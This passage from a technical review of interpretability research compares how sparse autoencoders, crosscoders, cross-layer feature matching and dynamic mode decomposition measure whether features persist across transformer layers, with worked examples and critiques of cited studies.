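A trained dictionary is also only one of many that training could have produced. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model it covers, only 30% of features had a close counterpart in the other SAE. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so each dictionary lacked some interpretable features that the other contained.

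### What counts as the same feature

Researchers have linked features across layers in three main ways.

| Method | Two layers have the same feature if | What can change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary trained on all layers | it has the same direction at both | which tokens activate it, and how strongly |
| Crosscoder | one shared activation describes both | its direction and size |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | two entries are similar enough, or are each other's best match | whatever the similarity measure ignores |

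In the earlier notation for a mode, a(l)·c(i)·v, a shared dictionary fixes the direction v, while a crosscoder fixes the token profile c(i). Matching can compare either directions or token profiles. Sharing a dictionary also has a practical motivation, since training a separate SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute and often produces redundant features, according to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025).

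### One direction for all layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to the states of every layer of BERT, Google's 12-layer model. For each row, they ran an optimisation to find the few non-negative activations that best rebuilt it, rather than using a trained encoder. In the example above, this method would recover the second and third features at close to full strength.

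For each feature and layer, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest activations. The averages changed smoothly from layer to layer, and the researchers concluded that a strong early feature continues to the last layer, with its weight gradually falling as other features join it.

One feature in the shared dictionary responds to the word "left". At layer 0 it is equally active whether "left" is a verb or another part of speech. By layer 4 it is much more active for the verb, and a classifier using only this activation identifies the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. The feature's direction is the same at both layers by construction, but it responds more selectively at layer 4.

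The 1,000 largest activations can come from different tokens at each layer, so the smooth averages don't show that any particular token keeps a feature. A feature could last only one layer on every token and still have a smooth curve. BERT also normalises the stream itself after each block, which shrinks older content, so the gradual decline may not occur in pre-norm models.

### The multi-layer SAE

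Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream states from all layers, treating the state at each layer as a separate training example (*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, 2024). They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards. They took measurements on single tokens as well as on the whole sample.

Lawson and colleagues used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters in their main experiments. The dictionaries had 64 features per channel, so the dictionary for Pythia-70m, which has 512 channels, had 32,768 features. TopK kept 32 features active for each row. They standardised the rows, trained the dictionaries on 1 billion tokens and measured the results on 10 million held-out tokens.

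The reconstructions missed 8 to 11% of the variance. Replacing the real states with them raised the models' cross-entropy loss by 0.40 to 0.57. These figures are comparable to those for SAEs trained on single layers, but they mean that the active features did not capture all the information.

To measure how a feature j is spread over layers on a token t, Lawson and colleagues divide its activation at each layer by its total over layers:

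P(l | t, j) = zⱼ(t, l) / Σₘ zⱼ(t, m).

These shares add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over layer numbers. Its variance is zero if the feature is active at one layer only. Pooling the tokens on which a feature is active gives a second variance, for the feature as a whole, and pooling all features gives a third, for the entire dictionary. The variance for a feature splits exactly into two parts:

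pooled variance = average single-token variance + variance of the tokens' mean layers.

The pooled share is a feature's pooled variance divided by the variance for the whole dictionary. The single-token share is the average single-token variance divided by the pooled variance. Lawson and colleagues average the variances over features before dividing.

A 12-layer example shows what the ratios can and can't distinguish. If the dictionary as a whole is equally active at every layer, the total variance is 11.9. A feature fires on two tokens, A and B, with equal strength wherever it is active.

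| Layers active on A | Layers active on B | Pooled variance | Pooled share | Average single-token variance | Single-token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9.0 | 76% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 to 4 | 8 to 10 | 9.7 | 81% | 0.7 | 7% |
| 3 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 4.0 | 34% | 4.0 | 100% |

The feature that fires at layer 3 on one token and layer 9 on the other has a large pooled share but never lasts more than one layer. The feature that stays on for seven layers has the smallest pooled share of the three. A large pooled share therefore shows that a direction recurs at different depths across the text, but does not show that it persists on any token.

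In the Pythia models, the pooled share was 54 to 88% and generally rose with model size, while the single-token share was only about 1 to 10%. Features therefore mostly did not stay active across layers, contrary to expectation. In a sample prompt, most features were active at a single layer, although that layer could differ from token to token.

Lawson and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma result deserves less weight because replacing that model's states with their reconstructions raised its loss by 1.48.

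### From variance to lifetime

The single-token share does not determine how many layers features last, because different distributions of lifetimes can produce the same share. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is 47.9. If the pooled share is 80% and the single-token share is 5%, the average single-token variance is 1.9. A feature equally active over n consecutive layers has a variance of (n² − 1)/12, so this average would fit features that all last about five layers. It would also fit a mixture in which 96% of features last one layer and 4% last all 24. The sample prompts look more like the mixture.

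Lawson and colleagues also tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, which maps each layer's states towards the last layer's directions. They applied it before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder in the three Pythia models with trained lenses available. The pooled share fell to between 37 and 41% across dictionary sizes and the single-token share rose, although they had expected features to be active at more layers.

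Part of that rise may come only from a smaller denominator, because the single-token share is the single-token variance divided by the pooled variance. If the pooled share falls from 70% to 40% and the single-token variance stays the same, the single-token share grows by a factor of 1.75. Some of the rise is probably real, because the activations in the sample prompt also spread over somewhat more layers.

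The pooled share may have fallen because some of the original recurrence was spurious. If a direction encodes one property at layer 3 and an unrelated one at layer 9, a shared dictionary can treat them as a single feature, and translation may then separate them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The lens also corrects imperfectly for drift, because it can add content that the model computes only in later layers.

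### A separate direction at each layer

A crosscoder allows for drift by design. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe it as a dictionary that reads all layers together and produces one list of activations for each token:

z = ReLU(Σ E(l)·h(l) + b), summed over layers,

ĥ(l) = D(l)·z + b′(l).

A feature has one activation on each token but a separate column in every D(l). The length of its column in D(l) shows how strongly the feature contributes at layer l, and the column's direction can change from layer to layer. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's column lengths over all layers.

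Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, it had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which indicates that many of the separate features duplicated one another across layers. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computing power as the SAEs to reach the same loss. They describe the results as preliminary in a note published by Anthropic.

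Most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many were still substantially strong at most or all layers. Their directions were far more similar across layers than chance would predict, but drifted considerably, even over layers where the feature stayed strong. Some features kept a stable direction for as long as they lasted, while others lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections do not simply carry these features forward unchanged.

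Another of their crosscoders compared the stream before a feed-forward block with the block's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream before the block, those only in the output, and those in both. For features in both, the direction in the stream and the direction in the output had a weak positive relation on average. Feed-forward blocks may therefore rewrite many existing features along a different axis, and a dictionary with fixed directions would make those features look short-lived.

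They also limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers and varied the window from one layer to all 18. The loss improved roughly in proportion to the window's width, so there was no typical lifetime beyond which sharing features across more layers stopped helping.

### Why crosscoder lifetimes differ from multi-layer SAE lifetimes

A crosscoder feature has only one activation per token, so its profile over layers is the same for every token. A single crosscoder feature therefore cannot describe something that fires at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another. The crosscoder would have to merge the two cases or learn a separate feature for each. Lawson and colleagues rejected a similar design because it would not let them follow activations across layers.

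A long column at a late layer can also represent new content. If a marker for the token "New" in early layers often occurs with a prediction of "York" in later ones, the crosscoder can assign both to one feature, with a different direction at each layer. The feature would then appear to last through the whole model even if the marker for "New" had disappeared. Persistence in a crosscoder therefore means only that something at a later layer varies with the same activation, not that the original vector has survived.

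The penalty can have the opposite effect and make features look shorter-lived than they are. It penalizes column length at the same rate at every layer. Suppose a feature's true lengths at three layers are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the penalty shortens each by 0.2. The fitted lengths are then 0.8, 0.3 and zero, so the feature seems to disappear at the third layer. Lindsey and colleagues considered penalizing the length of all the columns taken as one vector, which would shrink weak layers less, but they used the sum of the separate lengths in all their experiments. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes a general form of the crosscoder that uses TopK or a variant of it and trains on reconstruction error alone. Comparing layer profiles from the two versions would show how much of the peak at one layer comes from the penalty.

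*ChronoLens* (2026) describes a related problem in crosscoders that compare languages and historical periods. Column lengths can make features look more specific to one condition than they are when training suppresses a shared direction or splits one mechanism between several features. *ChronoLens* therefore counts a crosscoder as having separated its conditions only if it finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as a null version does. A similar baseline would help in testing claims that features belong to particular layers.

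### Matching by activation

The third approach trains an SAE at each layer, then looks for corresponding features. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared activations in GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. Each layer's SAE had 24,576 features. A feature "passed through" if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some feature at the next layer.

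More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. Some features lasted much longer. One for the word "panic" had a close match at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. If half the features survived each layer, independently of whether they had survived earlier ones, only 3% would last five layers.

The correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict. If two rare features are either on or off, and one fires on every token that activates the other and some others, their correlation is about the square root of the ratio of their frequencies, so the match fails if the later feature fires on 11% more tokens. If a feature splits into two that each fire on half of its tokens, each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original. The original then counts as having disappeared, even though the two new features together fire on the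 same tokens.

Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold by showing an experimenter pairs of feature descriptions and searching for the level that separated equivalent features from similar ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and some were wrong. Two features with a correlation of 0.998 seemed to have different meanings until the researchers checked the text and found that both responded to "aur". Mistakes like this would raise the threshold and make lifetimes look shorter.

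They also found features that combined earlier ones, such as a feature for Estonia that fired almost only when two features in the previous layer were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. A feature can therefore lack a single counterpart in the next layer because that layer has combined it with something else.

### Matching by direction

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched features across layers by comparing SAE weights, without running any text through the model. They used the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. Their method pairs each feature at one layer with exactly one at another, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between weights. Before pairing, it multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's JumpReLU threshold. Because the thresholds rise with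 the norm of the residual stream, this puts the directions on each layer's true scale.

A second language model then judged whether the descriptions of paired features had the same meaning. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity fell gradually but remained significant for about five layers. Chaining matches from one layer to the next worked adequately over short distances but became less accurate than direct matching over longer ones.

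In the earliest layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. At least part of this apparent feature turnover came from the SAEs' uneven sparsity rather than from the model. The SAEs for the first five layers averaged 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 active features per row, while most later ones averaged 70 to 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's states much better.

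One-to-one matching also has no natural way to record that a feature has disappeared, because it gives every feature a partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can select the same partner for a feature even when the feature and its partner are poorly aligned, since each method only finds the best available complete pairing.

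Balagansky and colleagues tested the matches by skipping a layer. They computed the features before it, transferred each activation to its matched feature at the next layer, and rebuilt the state from there. Beyond layer 10, this did little damage. But a baseline that assumed no change, reusing the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier state without matching, worked about as well or better. The test therefore shows that a single later layer changes the state only modestly, and gives little evidence that the matches captured that change.

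In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) relaxed the rule to let several later features share one predecessor. For each feature in Gemma 2 2B, they found the most similar direction in each of the previous layer's state, the attention output and the feed-forward output, then recorded which matches were active on the same token. Their thresholds for high and low similarity differed by layer.

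The origin of features was uncertain in layers 0 to 5 and more stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features had a predecessor in the previous layer's state. Features that came only from the feed-forward block became less common after layer 18, which suggests that later layers create fewer new features. Chance cannot easily explain these matches, because when 75 of 16,384 features are active, a randomly chosen feature has only a 0.5% chance of being active.

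This result and the 80% turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in late layers could both hold, even in the same model, though they seem to conflict. If half the features at a layer vanish and each of the others has two successors in the next layer, every feature in the next layer has a predecessor, but only half the old features survived. Laptev and colleagues looked for each feature's predecessor and allowed features to share one. The two groups also studied different models.

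Laptev and colleagues then removed predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 to test whether later features switched off. Removing the closest match switched off the later feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. The effect was weaker when the later feature also had an active match in the attention or feed-forward output. Part of the effect doesn't depend on what the layer does. The stream is a sum, so removing a direction before a layer also lowers the input to any later feature that reads a similar direction.

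Evidence from larger models is more limited. Balagansky and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test on Llama 3.1 8B and gave a few example chains from layer 10 to layer 28. Laptev and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern of origins with SAEs for the same model. Neither check is a new measurement of average lifetime.

### When a feature switches off but its information remains

An SAE feature can become inactive for reasons that have little to do with the model losing information. One reason is that a TopK encoder keeps only a fixed number of features active. If a feature ranks 30th at layer 5, and layer 6 adds three stronger features without changing its coefficient, the feature drops to 33rd and an encoder with k = 32 sets its activation to zero. Lawson and colleagues also standardised the rows, which shrinks a fixed coefficient when the rest of its row grows.

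They trained SAEs with budgets of 16 to 512 active features per row. With larger budgets, features were active at more layers on average, up to a point. These averages pooled many tokens, so they don't show how much the budget shortens a feature's run on a single token.

Feature splitting is another reason. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often breaks into several narrower ones, and in a dictionary that covers all layers, it can also break by depth. If a direction turns by 60 degrees between early and late layers, one entry halfway between is 30 degrees from each end and captures 75% of the squared length there, while two entries, one for each end, can capture all of it. Training a large enough dictionary would therefore favour two features, each active over half the depth, for what might be one continuing property.

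Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by comparing all the directions in their dictionaries. As a control, they made sets of noisy copies, one for each layer, whose cosines clustered around 0.5. The real dictionaries had far fewer similar pairs. In Pythia-70m, the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.275, compared with about 0.18 for the same number of random directions. Close copies at every layer are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

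More distant copies are harder to exclude. Henry found an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the two ends of a region, which is almost the same as the cosine between nearest neighbours in Pythia-70m. Two entries for one property whose direction drifts across layers could be that far apart and pass the duplicate test, if no other entry covered the layers between them.

The apparent effect of dictionary size also reverses depending on the measure. Larger dictionaries increased the pooled share of variance but reduced the number of layers at which an average feature was active. Lawson and colleagues counted a feature as active at a layer only if it was active there on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. With 32,768 features and 32 active per row, the average feature is active on 9,766 tokens at each layer, just below that threshold. Doubling the dictionary halves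 this average, so the layer count can fall even if features last as long as before.

Drift can switch off a feature without competition or splitting. At Henry's average turn of about 45 degrees per layer, a fixed encoder direction would pick up only 71% of a feature's strength after one layer, and 50% after two if the turns were at right angles to each other. That could be enough for the feature to fall below a threshold or out of the top 32. Lindsey and colleagues reported a weak relation between directions before and after a feed-forward block, which also supports drift as an explanation. If drift were the whole explanation, the tuned lens should have restored many of these features, but it only spread single-token activations over slightly more layers.

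Balcells and colleagues tested whether vanished features were still present but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. They measured the next SAE's reconstruction error along each vanished feature's old direction. They found no sign of the features there and suggest that the features may have split or merged. The test would miss a feature that had rotated away from its old direction. It would also miss one that the next SAE had reconstructed from a combination of other features, because that feature would leave nothing in the error.

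A stronger test would take tokens on which a feature is active at one layer and inactive at the next, and refit a probe on the second layer's full state to predict the earlier activation. If the probe succeeded on new texts, the information would still be available at the second layer, though the model might have recomputed it or might not be using it. To address use by the model, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) replaces a layer's state with its sparse reconstruction and measures the change in the predicted probabilities, then repeats this with the most active features removed.

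## Fitting linear dynamics along depth

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits one matrix to the step from each layer to the next, whereas matching features between layers only shows whether they recur. A mode's eigenvalue measures its persistence, but only if roughly the same linear map applies at every layer.

### The procedure

Peter Schmid published dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) in 2010 as a way to extract coherent structures from measurements of moving fluids. Applying DMD to a transformer means treating successive layers as successive points in time.

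1. Run texts through the model and pair each state h(l) with the next state h(l+1). Put the first state of each pair in a column of a matrix X, and the second in the same column of a matrix Y.
2. Apply SVD to X, so that X = UΣVᵀ, and keep only the r strongest directions. Without this step, a model with 4,096 channels would need a matrix with 16.8 million entries.
3. Fit the r × r matrix that best predicts the next state's coefficients along these directions. The least-squares solution is Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹.
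4. Find the eigenvectors w and eigenvalues λ of Ã.
5. Convert each eigenvector back into a direction in channel space, v = YVΣ⁻¹w. These directions are the modes.

If the fit is exact, a state that starts as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … becomes c₁λ₁ⁿv₁ + c₂λ₂ⁿv₂ + … after n layers. A mode grows if the absolute value of its eigenvalue is greater than 1 and decays if it is less than 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the state rotates. The direction that turned by 30 degrees per layer in an earlier example has eigenvalues 0.87 ± 0.5i, which both have absolute value 1, so DMD represents it as a plane that persists indefinitely, even though a fixed probe fails after three layers.

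Researchers can also pair successive tokens instead of successive layers. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) does this with the feed-forward outputs of a single layer in models fine-tuned to classify text. It uses the five strongest modes to rank the input words by importance, and reports that these rankings matched those of GPT-4.1 better than rankings from PCA did. An eigenvalue from such a fit describes persistence along the text, not across layers.

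### The Koopman operator

Transformer layers are not linear, but the Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931, gives a linear fit a theoretical basis. It acts on measurements of the state h instead of on h itself. If F is the layer and g is any measurement, the operator turns g(h) into g(F(h)), the same measurement one layer later. This operation is linear in g even when F is not linear in h, but a complete description may need infinitely many measurements. Sometimes a few are enough. For example, if a layer maps (x, y) to (0.9x, 0.5y + x²), no matrix acting on x and y can reproduce the map. With x² as a third measurement, the next values are 0.9x, 0.5y + x² and 0.81x², which are all linear combinations of x, y and x². Ordinary DMD uses the channels as measurements, and extended versions add nonlinear functions of them.

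### From eigenvalues to half-lives

A mode has lost half its strength when |λ|ⁿ = 1/2. Solving for n gives its half-life in layers:

n = ln(1/2) / ln|λ|.

The raw coefficient of a mode changes by a factor of |λ| per layer. If the norm of the stream grows by 5% per layer, the coefficient relative to the norm changes by a factor of |λ|/1.05 instead. For a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, this relative coefficient halves every ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14, layers.

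| Absolute value of λ | Half-life of the raw coefficient | Half-life relative to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | None (it grows) | None (it stays constant) |
| 1.00 | None (it stays constant) | 14 layers |
| 0.98 | 34 layers | 10 layers |
| 0.90 | 7 layers | 4 to 5 layers |

Half-lives are very sensitive to errors in eigenvalues close to 1. *Intrinsic Structure* compared fits to separate halves of its data, with about 100,000 samples, and found distances of 0.007 to 0.041 between their eigenvalues. Lowering an eigenvalue of 0.98 by 0.04 cuts the half-life from 34 layers to 11.

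Eigenvalues can also be a poor guide to what happens over a few layers. The earlier two-channel layer, which maps (a, b) to (a + 3b, 0.9b), has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.9, so neither mode grows. Yet the state (0, 1) has a length of 3.1 after one layer and 19.5 after ten. This starting state is the sum of two much longer vectors, (30, 0) and (−30, 1), which lie along the two eigenvectors and almost cancel. As the second vector decays, it cancels less of the first, so the state gets longer.

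The condition number of the eigenvector matrix measures how large this effect can be. It is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and about 60 in this example. *Intrinsic Structure* reports 38 for its fit to Gemma-2-2B, 79 for GPT-2 small and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base. With values this high, a half-life describes how fast a coefficient decays in skewed coordinates, and the state itself can grow while every coefficient shrinks.

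*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim et al., 2026) fits a separate operator to each layer of an untrained transformer and uses the eigenvalues to predict whether training will become unstable. Over 48 layers, an eigenvalue of 1.1 multiplies a signal by 97, while 0.9 reduces it to 0.6% of its original size. Because the weights are random, the paper's eigenvalues don't show which modes a trained model preserves.

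### One map for each subject

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied DMD to seven Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, they used 100 questions and fitted one map, with r = 100, to all layers at once. For Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, this gave 3,600 pairs of states per map.

In the test, each map predicted every state from the true state one layer earlier. The error averaged 18.4% of the state's length in Qwen2.5-3B. Variance explained, defined as 1 minus the squared relative error, averaged 0.91 over the layers.

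| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Between layers 3 and 33 | About 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The other models showed the same pattern. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the interior of the network is nearly linear and that the nonlinearity is concentrated at its two ends.

Predicting that the state does not change is also quite accurate. On five of the subjects, this prediction had an error of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for DMD. The fitted map removed 22% of the error, or about 40% of the squared error. Most of the 0.99 comes from the similarity between neighbouring states, which residual addition alone produces.

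Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear form of DMD. Its lowest error was 0.64, more than twice the error of predicting no change, so the nonlinear method fitted poorly. They take this result as support for the linear version, but it doesn't show that the layers have little nonlinearity to capture.

### The missing centring step

Kayal and Dashti's procedure does not subtract the mean state, and their measure of variance explained compares the error with the full length of the state. A component that every text shares can therefore produce a high score by itself. In the earlier example, where the shared vector is ten times as long as the text-specific part, a map that preserves only the shared vector explains 0.99 of the squared length.

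Another simple baseline adds each layer's average step to the no-change prediction. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) found that a shift common to all tokens made up 76% of the squared step at a typical layer in two Pythia models. If the share were the same in Qwen2.5-3B, adding the average step would reduce the no-change error from 0.245 to about 0.12, below DMD's 0.190. Quemy averaged states over many contexts, which probably raises the share, so the improvement might be smaller. The comparison would be easy to run on the Qwen states.

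Kayal and Dashti do not describe a separate set of prompts for measuring the error. The rank of each map equals the number of prompts, so a fit could in principle give each prompt its own direction. Testing on new prompts is the only way to tell whether a map holds for the subject in general.

### Subject fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti used the subspace spanned by the 50 strongest modes as a fingerprint of each subject. They tested whether it was reproducible by splitting each subject's prompts in half and fitting a map to each half. In Qwen2.5-3B, a fingerprint from one half was closest to the same subject's fingerprint from the other half in 97% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance.

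This figure is a retrieval rate, not an overlap between subspaces. If every subject's two halves overlapped by 0.50 and no two subjects overlapped by more than 0.45, retrieval would be perfect even though half of each fingerprint had failed to reproduce.

The fingerprints also group related subjects. For 72% of subjects, the nearest fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Fingerprints using a single mode reached only 44%, and most of the improvement came by the tenth mode. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that an average state or an ordinary PCA subspace might give similar results. The fingerprints are therefore good evidence that the states differ by subject, but not that the dynamics do. Kayal and Dashti also report no eigenvalues, and therefore no half-lives for the modes.

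### Accurate steps and long-range persistence

A state can completely lose its original direction over several layers even when each one-step prediction is very accurate. Suppose a state keeps its length but turns by 10 degrees at every layer. Predicting no change gives an error of 17% at each step and a variance explained of 0.97. After nine layers, the state is perpendicular to where it started.

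A longer test would start from an early state and repeatedly apply the map to its own predictions, so errors would build up. If each step adds an unrelated error of 18% of the state's length and nothing shrinks the earlier errors, the total error reaches 100% of that length after about 30 steps.

Quemy ran such a test on Pythia-160M with a model that predicts each step from the steps of nearby tokens and adds random noise. Starting from real states at layer 0 and applying the model twelve times gave states that were too close together, with only 53% of the real spread halfway through the network. When each simulated token reused the sequence of prediction errors from one real token instead of drawing new noise at each layer, the spread was 93 to 119% of the real value over the first eleven layers.

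Quemy's explanation is that the apparent noise contains token-specific information that lasts across layers. If so, a token's prediction error at one layer would be related to its error at the next, a form of persistence that the fitted map misses. But the test measured only the spread of the simulated tokens, not whether each one ended up in the right place.

In Quemy's data, how closely a token's state aligned with the layer's average state did persist over the full depth. In Pythia-160M, the rank correlation between this alignment at the start and at the end was 0.76. The corresponding correlation for the norm was −0.17, so not every quantity persists this way. In the larger Pythia-410M, however, the norm's correlation was +0.47, so the contrast may not be general.

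### The dispute over linearity

Quemy's title seems to contradict Kayal and Dashti, but the two studies measure different things.

| | Kayal and Dashti | Quemy |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven Qwen2.5 and Llama models | Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M |
| States | One per prompt and layer | Mostly averages over all positions with the same next token |
| Linear map | One matrix for all layers | A matrix and an offset for each layer |
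| Prediction scored | The next state | The step to the next state |
| Simple baseline | A prediction of zero or no change | The average step |
| Test data | No separate set described | Held-out tokens |

The most important difference is whether the score includes the skip connection (also called the residual connection). *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev et al., 2024) reports a similarity of about 0.99 between neighbouring layers after the best linear alignment. This score includes everything the skip connection carries forward.

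Subtracting the skip connection doesn't change the error of a least-squares fit, but it makes the target much smaller. A map can therefore score well on the next state while predicting the step, the change the layer makes, only moderately well. Suppose the next state has a squared length of 100 and the step has a squared length of 6, which matches the no-change error of 0.245. A map with a squared error of 1 then scores 0.99 for the state and 0.83 for the step. With a squared error of 3, the scores are 0.97 and 0.50.

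Quemy measured how well a linear map with an offset predicts the change in Pythia-160M's residual stream from one layer to the next. In a reduced space of 16 dimensions, the map explained a median of 69% of the variance in these changes. Adding squares and products of the coordinates raised the median to 83% and improved the prediction at all twelve transitions.

However, most of this apparent nonlinearity comes from reducing the states to 16 dimensions. Quemy constructed artificial steps that were exactly linear, apart from an offset and noise, in all 768 channels. After the same reduction, the quadratic map again outperformed the linear map at all twelve transitions, with 88% of its original advantage. The reduction discards channels that affect the step. Because the states form a curved cloud, the squares and products of the remaining coordinates help predict what those channels contained.

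At full width, a nonlinear network improved only slightly on the linear map for averaged states, and Quemy estimates that about 3% of the step is nonlinear. For 64,000 individual states, the estimate varied from 2% to 25% across layers, with a median of 17%. Averaging over contexts removes much of a layer's response to a particular text, and with it most of the nonlinearity.

The two studies are compatible because a layer can leave most of the state unchanged, make a mostly linear change, and still have a nonlinear part that matters. The 17% figure is more informative about what a single layer does, although it comes from one small model in a single-author preprint. Neither study shows how much the nonlinear part affects the model's output.

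"Linear" also has a third meaning in this literature. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* shows that, for one fixed input, a linear system can reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly, but the system's matrix is different for every input. Similarly, x² equals 3x when x is 3 and 5x when x is 5, but no single multiplier works for both. Such a system can help analyse one prediction, but it doesn't give modes with the same growth rate across texts.

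### Testing one map for all layers

*Intrinsic Structure* tested whether the same linear dynamics apply at every analysed layer, as a single half-life assumes. It fitted a separate matrix to each layer, then one matrix to all of them together, and compared the errors on new transitions.

| Model | Error with separate maps | Error with one map | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 | 65% |
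| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 | 19% |

The eigenvalues also typically differed 3 to 12 times as much between neighbouring analysed layers as between two fits to different data from the same layer. A single map therefore does not fit all layers in these three models. The penalty for using one is smallest in the largest model, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend with size.

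When the map changes from layer to layer, the eigenvalues of the individual layers no longer give a half-life for the whole network. Suppose one layer maps (a, b) to (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b), and the next maps (a, b) to (0.5a, 2a + 0.5b). Each has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, which implies a half-life of one layer, but together they stretch one direction by a factor of about 4.5. Researchers have to multiply the layer matrices in order and examine the product to find which directions persist.

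A shared map can also make a linear layer look nonlinear. Kayal and Dashti attribute their map's score of −0.04 on the first transition to strong nonlinearity, but the first layer might instead apply a linear map very different from the one that fits the other 35 transitions. When Quemy fitted each layer of Pythia-160M separately, a linear map explained 73% of the variance in the first step of the averaged states. The last transition is a better candidate for real nonlinearity. A linear map explained 66% of the variance there and a nonlinear estimator explained 96%, because the transition includes the model's final normalisation.

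### Reusing nonlinear blocks

A transformer might repeat much the same operation over several layers, then switch to another. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They measured how similar each token's states were between layers, then used an algorithm to group consecutive layers so that similarity was high within groups and low between them.

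They then trained a new model with one transformer block per group, applying each block as many times as its group had layers. They trained it to match the original model's state at every layer, with each step taking the previous step's output as input. For DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the new model recovered 96% of the original's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with two blocks and 98% with three.

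These results cover the whole depth of the network, so they avoid the main weakness of one-step prediction. But they do not support linear dynamics, because each reused block contains attention and a nonlinear feed-forward network, and so has no fixed eigenvalues or half-lives. A model could also recover 96% of the accuracy without preserving every mode in the original states.

Jacobs and colleagues also swapped layers in the original model to test whether similar layers do the same job, since similarity alone doesn't prove it. Swaps within a group preserved accuracy, while swaps between groups made the model fail. The grouping depends partly on training. When training randomly skipped layers, models became easier to imitate with repeated blocks, probably because each layer had to work with inputs from several depths.

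In *Dynamic Mode Decomposition along Depth in Vision Transformers*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) use DMD to test the stricter idea that a low-rank linear map can replace a whole group of layers. They aim to make the models smaller.

### Small linear models around one prompt

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) uses a different linear map for each layer and prompt. Each map describes how a small change to the last token's state alters that token's state at the next layer, with the other tokens' states held fixed. Holding them fixed introduces no error in GPT-2 models, because attention never carries information from the last token back to earlier ones.

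They then reduced the maps to 32 dimensions. The first was the direction of a concept such as toxicity, which they took from the difference between the average states of two groups of texts. They found the other 31 by following that direction as later layers transformed it.

The reduced maps predict how much a small addition along the concept direction at each layer will change the concept's score at the end of the network. Nettasinghe and Joseph compared these predictions with measured effects on other prompts in ten classification tasks. The table gives the average correlations across layers.

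| Model | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

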